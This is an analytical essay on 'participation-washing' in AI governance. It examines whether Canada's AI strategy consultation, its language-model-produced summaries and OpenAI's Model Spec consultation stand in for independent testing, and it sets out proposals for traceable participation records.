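The term "participation-washing" owes much of its use in AI to a paper Sloane and colleagues first circulated in 2020. They warned machine-learning researchers about an impulse they had seen in other fields, where international development agencies had used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes and town planners' consultations had often made unjust plans look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues worried mainly about exploitation. Nadia Nadesan came closer to the problem of missing checks in Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* (2024). She compared participation-washing to security theatre and wrote that, at worst, it signals to the public that there are safeguards "when there are none".

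A consultation hides missing verification when three conditions are met: an organisation offers it as the answer to a factual question about a system, nobody has independently tested the claim, and readers think somebody checked.

Suppose a tenant asks whether the city's housing software gives equal points to households in equal need, and the city replies that it held twelve workshops and "built the system with the community". If nobody independent has tested the scoring, that reply is participation-washing. The same reply would not be participation-washing if the tenant had asked whether the city should rank households by need at all, because the workshops are relevant to that question. It also would not be participation-washing if the city had added that the scoring was still untested.

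What matters here is what readers believe, not the city's motives, since a sincere press officer can mislead people as easily as a cynical one. Readers' beliefs are the hardest part to establish. A researcher could show one group the city's full statement and another group the same statement with the workshops left out, then ask both whether an outsider had tested the software. If many more people in the first group said yes, mentioning the workshops had created a false impression.

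Consultations can be poor without hiding anything, and none of the critics cited here says that a government passed one off as a test. In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on its plans for a national AI strategy. Critics thought this too short and the accompanying expert task force too close to industry, and in January 2026 they started a rival consultation, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026). In Ontario, people who commented on a bill to regulate AI in public bodies largely agreed on what was wrong with it, but legislators passed it mostly unchanged after two rounds of comment, according to Open North's *Reflecting on the missed opportunity of Ontario's Bill 194*. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which examines public comments on AI policy in three countries, argues that policymakers are not really listening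 to citizens.

An excellent consultation can hide the fact that nobody has checked the system. A city might run a citizens' assembly for a year, adopt every recommendation, and then cite the assembly as proof that its software adds up points correctly. This might mislead people more than a token consultation would, because they would have good reason to respect the assembly.

### Why companies consult

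The best account of companies' motives is now dated, because it comes from interviews that Groves and colleagues conducted with people at AI labs between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several saw consultation as a way of doing good, or as something a company owes the people its technology affects. Others saw a commercial benefit, since talking to people helps a company build what they want. Staff who hoped to use participation to reduce bias often had to justify it to colleagues by its effect on revenue.

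One interviewee at a large company said colleagues could treat a consultation as settling a question of fairness: "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine". The same person recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. These are the most damaging remarks in the study, but they come from one person and may describe only one company.

The interviewees also said that companies did so little of this work because it took time and money, few employees had the skills, and often nobody was responsible for it. People found it hard to comment usefully on a general-purpose model that others might put to almost any use. When companies did consult someone, it was usually an outside expert rather than a member of the public. Interviewees even listed audits and impact assessments among participatory methods, and anyone who groups them this way could easily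 mistake a consultation for a check.

Interviewees saw little incentive to publish what they had done, partly because it might reveal commercial secrets. This counts against the idea that companies consulted mainly to reassure outsiders. A consultation that outsiders never hear about cannot mislead them, though it can reassure the company's own managers. The reluctance to publish is not universal, since Anthropic and OpenAI have since released detailed accounts of public consultations. The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers sent 47 personal invitations and ended up with 12 interviewees, many of whom were already interested in participation.

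### How well Canada's summaries covered what people wrote

An organisation's account of a consultation is a factual claim, and outsiders can test it if they can see what people wrote. Canada's consultation on its AI strategy gave them an unusual chance to do so, because the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published the answers as well as its report. According to the report, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 people sent over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. ISED used four language models to read the answers and identify common themes.

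Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the English answers on two topics (education and skills, and safe AI and public trust) with ISED's six-sentence summary for each topic. The study's 5,253 records come from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics.

Mahajan used a program that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. A person's coverage is the similarity between their submission and whichever summary sentence comes closest to it:

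c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's submission, sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j, and cos is cosine similarity. Suppose a parent writes that schools should keep AI out of classrooms, and the submission's similarities to the summary's six sentences are 0.12, 0.31, 0.25, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.29. The parent's coverage is the highest of these, 0.31.

To judge the official summaries, Mahajan repeatedly drew six submissions at random and treated them as a summary. On education, the official summary's average coverage was 0.514, 9.1% lower than the random submissions' 0.565. On trust, it was 0.533, 8.0% lower than their 0.579. These percentages compare average similarity, so they do not mean that the government left out 8% or 9% of the participants.

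The shortfall disappears in what appears to be a later version of the paper, where Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on which program produced the embeddings. Random text probably did so well at first because six whole submissions can contain much more than six sentences. The study no longer supports the claim that the government summarised its citizens' submissions worse than chance.

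The original exclusion figures also mean less than they seem to. The first version classed 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust as "effectively excluded" because their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of scores fall below that line in any set that follows a bell curve. Even if a much better summary raised everyone's coverage, about a sixth of participants could still be classed as "excluded".

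Seeing who fell below the line is more informative. Mahajan had a program sort the submissions into groups with similar content, and a language model read ten typical examples from each group and gave the group a name. The table shows some of the groups in the first version.

| Topic | Group | People | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
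| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
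| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concluded that exclusion was concentrated among people who expressed dissent or scepticism, at rates of 33% to 88%. In the later version, coverage is still lowest among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight. But the pattern is less consistent than that conclusion suggests. Half the people who wanted transparency and regulation fell below the line, while almost none of the sceptics about AI in education did. The figures for the trust topic imply that at most about ten of the 415 people who doubted AI's trustworthiness were below it.

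Low coverage does not prove that officials ignored anyone. Mahajan gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The two phrases are only moderately similar, even though the summary keeps the point without the anger. ISED's summary on trust also did mention the critics, in a sentence about strong scepticism and demands for strict regulation.

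The same people tended to fare badly on both topics. Of those who answered on both, 154 fell below both cut-offs, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan attributes this partly to how people write, because short submissions had lower coverage and assertive ones higher. Another possible reason is that someone who rejects AI altogether will say so whatever the question.

The later version's most useful finding is that ISED could have covered the submissions better in a summary of the same length. Mahajan built summaries of that length from passages participants had written, and these summaries covered other people's submissions better, including those with the lowest coverage. Extracts may be harder to read than six sentences of official prose, but the government could have published both.

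Other outsiders found that the government's report had blurred disagreements. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, compared the report with the 32 papers written by the government's expert task force. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others warned that it would slow the use of AI and hurt Canadian firms, but the report presented trust as an agreed aim. Geist relied on AI summaries of the papers, as the government had, so the comparison shares some of the report's weaknesses.

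*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, an article by the technology news site BetaKit, counted keywords in the public's answers. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. ISED had given no figures for how common each view was. A keyword count cannot distinguish someone who fears for privacy from someone who thinks privacy rules go too far, but it does give readers a figure they can check.

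### Three cases put to the test

ISED's report on the consultation comes closest to participation-washing, because the department made a factual claim about the AI system that sorted the responses. It said staff had reviewed the results to make sure the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. BetaKit found that ISED had not explained how it measured this or what instructions it gave the models. Neither BetaKit nor Mahajan tested the 90% figure. An outsider could test it by having people sort 400 randomly chosen responses without seeing how the system had sorted them. This would estimate the system's accuracy to within about three percentage points, but the outsider would need ISED's category for each of those responses.

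BetaKit asked the minister's office how the system had weighted people's views. A spokesperson pointed to the public summary and the data file and said the government was continuing to strengthen engagement with underrepresented groups, but did not explain the weighting. Answering a question about how software works by talking about engagement is the first step in participation-washing. But the government did not claim that the number of participants proved the software accurate, and it made outside scrutiny easier by publishing the answers. A lawyer who had taken part in an earlier federal consultation told BetaKit that such reports are only meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". That is a fair defence of a short summary, but it does not support a figure of 90%.

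The strategy followed in June 2026. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the government promised laws, investments and programmes that would "ensure AI is adopted responsibly" and build trust. No independent test could yet have confirmed this promise, because it concerns future policy rather than how an existing system behaves. In *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, ISED recalls the October consultation and asks for more views to guide its next steps. Consultation is a proper way to decide what companies should have to disclose. The government would be participation-washing if it later cited these exercises as evidence that a particular system was safe.

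OpenAI's 2025 comparison of its Model Spec with public views is also not a case of consultation hiding a lack of checking, because the company used it to revise its rules, not to prove that ChatGPT followed them. The outside tests of its models against the Model Spec did not examine whether the changes the public prompted had altered any model, so OpenAI would need a new test before it could claim they had.

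None of these organisations meets the whole test, which suggests that critics should make the charge more sparingly. But three cases are too few to show how common the practice is. All three also involve published statements, which critics can scrutinise, and a company might be less careful in a sales meeting or a private briefing for councillors.

### Whether consultation leads to audits

Defenders of consultation can reply that it often creates pressure for independent checks. People who hear about a system may ask who has tested it, and their questions go on the record. Canada's consultation offers some support for this. ISED's summary of public views on trust mentions certification based on risk, and Geist expected public concern to push the government towards audits and regulation. Even the consultation's faults may have added to the pressure, because the groups that organised the rival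 exercise used their exercise to call for government regulation of AI.

None of this shows that the consultation caused anything. Some of the government's experts also wanted quick regulation, and other countries were already moving towards audits. In Amsterdam, staff had begun analysing Smart Check for bias before they first presented it to benefit recipients, so the consultation cannot have prompted that work.

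The opposite worry, that consultation makes audits less likely, is no better supported. The experiment on Indonesian roads provides only weak evidence of crowding out, and in that case the audits may have discouraged participation rather than the reverse. Officials who can point to a hundred workshops could still plausibly feel less need to pay for a test.

A government that holds many consultations could run an inexpensive experiment. It could tell a random half of the participants whether anyone independent had tested the system, and say nothing about testing to the rest. If no test had been done and far more people in the informed half asked for one, that would suggest consultations fail to produce pressure for audits partly because participants assume someone has already checked. The government could then see whether the requests led to any tests.

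### Records that outsiders can follow

Some researchers want organisations to keep better records of what happens to people's contributions. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, a "Participation Ledger" that links each contribution to a change in the system and to a test that others can repeat.

Suppose a tenant reports that the housing software takes points away from families who live with a grandparent. The city would give the report a permanent number and record how it recruited the tenant, what the tenant consented to and how much the tenant was paid. When the developer changed the scoring, the city would link the change to that number. The city would also write a test, such as 50 pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether a grandparent lives in the home, and record the results before and after the change.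 An outsider with access to the software could run the same 50 pairs on every later version to check whether the fault had returned.

This would make "we listened to tenants" a claim that someone could check. It would not prove that the tenant's report caused the change, since the developer might have planned it anyway. The tests would also cover only faults that people had thought to report, so a system could pass them all and still treat another group unfairly.

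The ledger could also let authorised community representatives pause a particular function within the organisation that uses the system, and pay people in credits when their tests kept finding faults. Mushkani acknowledges that payment can invite gaming and create new inequalities. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban-planning projects, most of which described participation in narrative form without linking contributions to specific changes. Nobody has yet tried the ledger on a working system, so it is unclear whether organisations would keep it up to date or agree to let residents pause functions.

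Other tools trace contributions only as far as the written summary. MIT Media Lab describes a system for civic leaders that links every statement in a summary to the people whose words support it. A reader could use these links to catch an invented claim, but not to find views that the summary left out. Mahajan's software instead starts from each submission and looks for its nearest match in the summary. It can also give participants a page where they can check whether the summary reflected what they wrote. An organisation that used both could show where its summary came from and whose views it had missed, but neither tool tests the AI system that people were consulted about.

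The simplest remedy is for an organisation that cites a consultation as a reason to trust its system to list alongside it the factual claims that nobody independent has tested. The city might write that 400 residents helped choose the rules for ranking households, and that no outsider has yet checked whether the software applies them.
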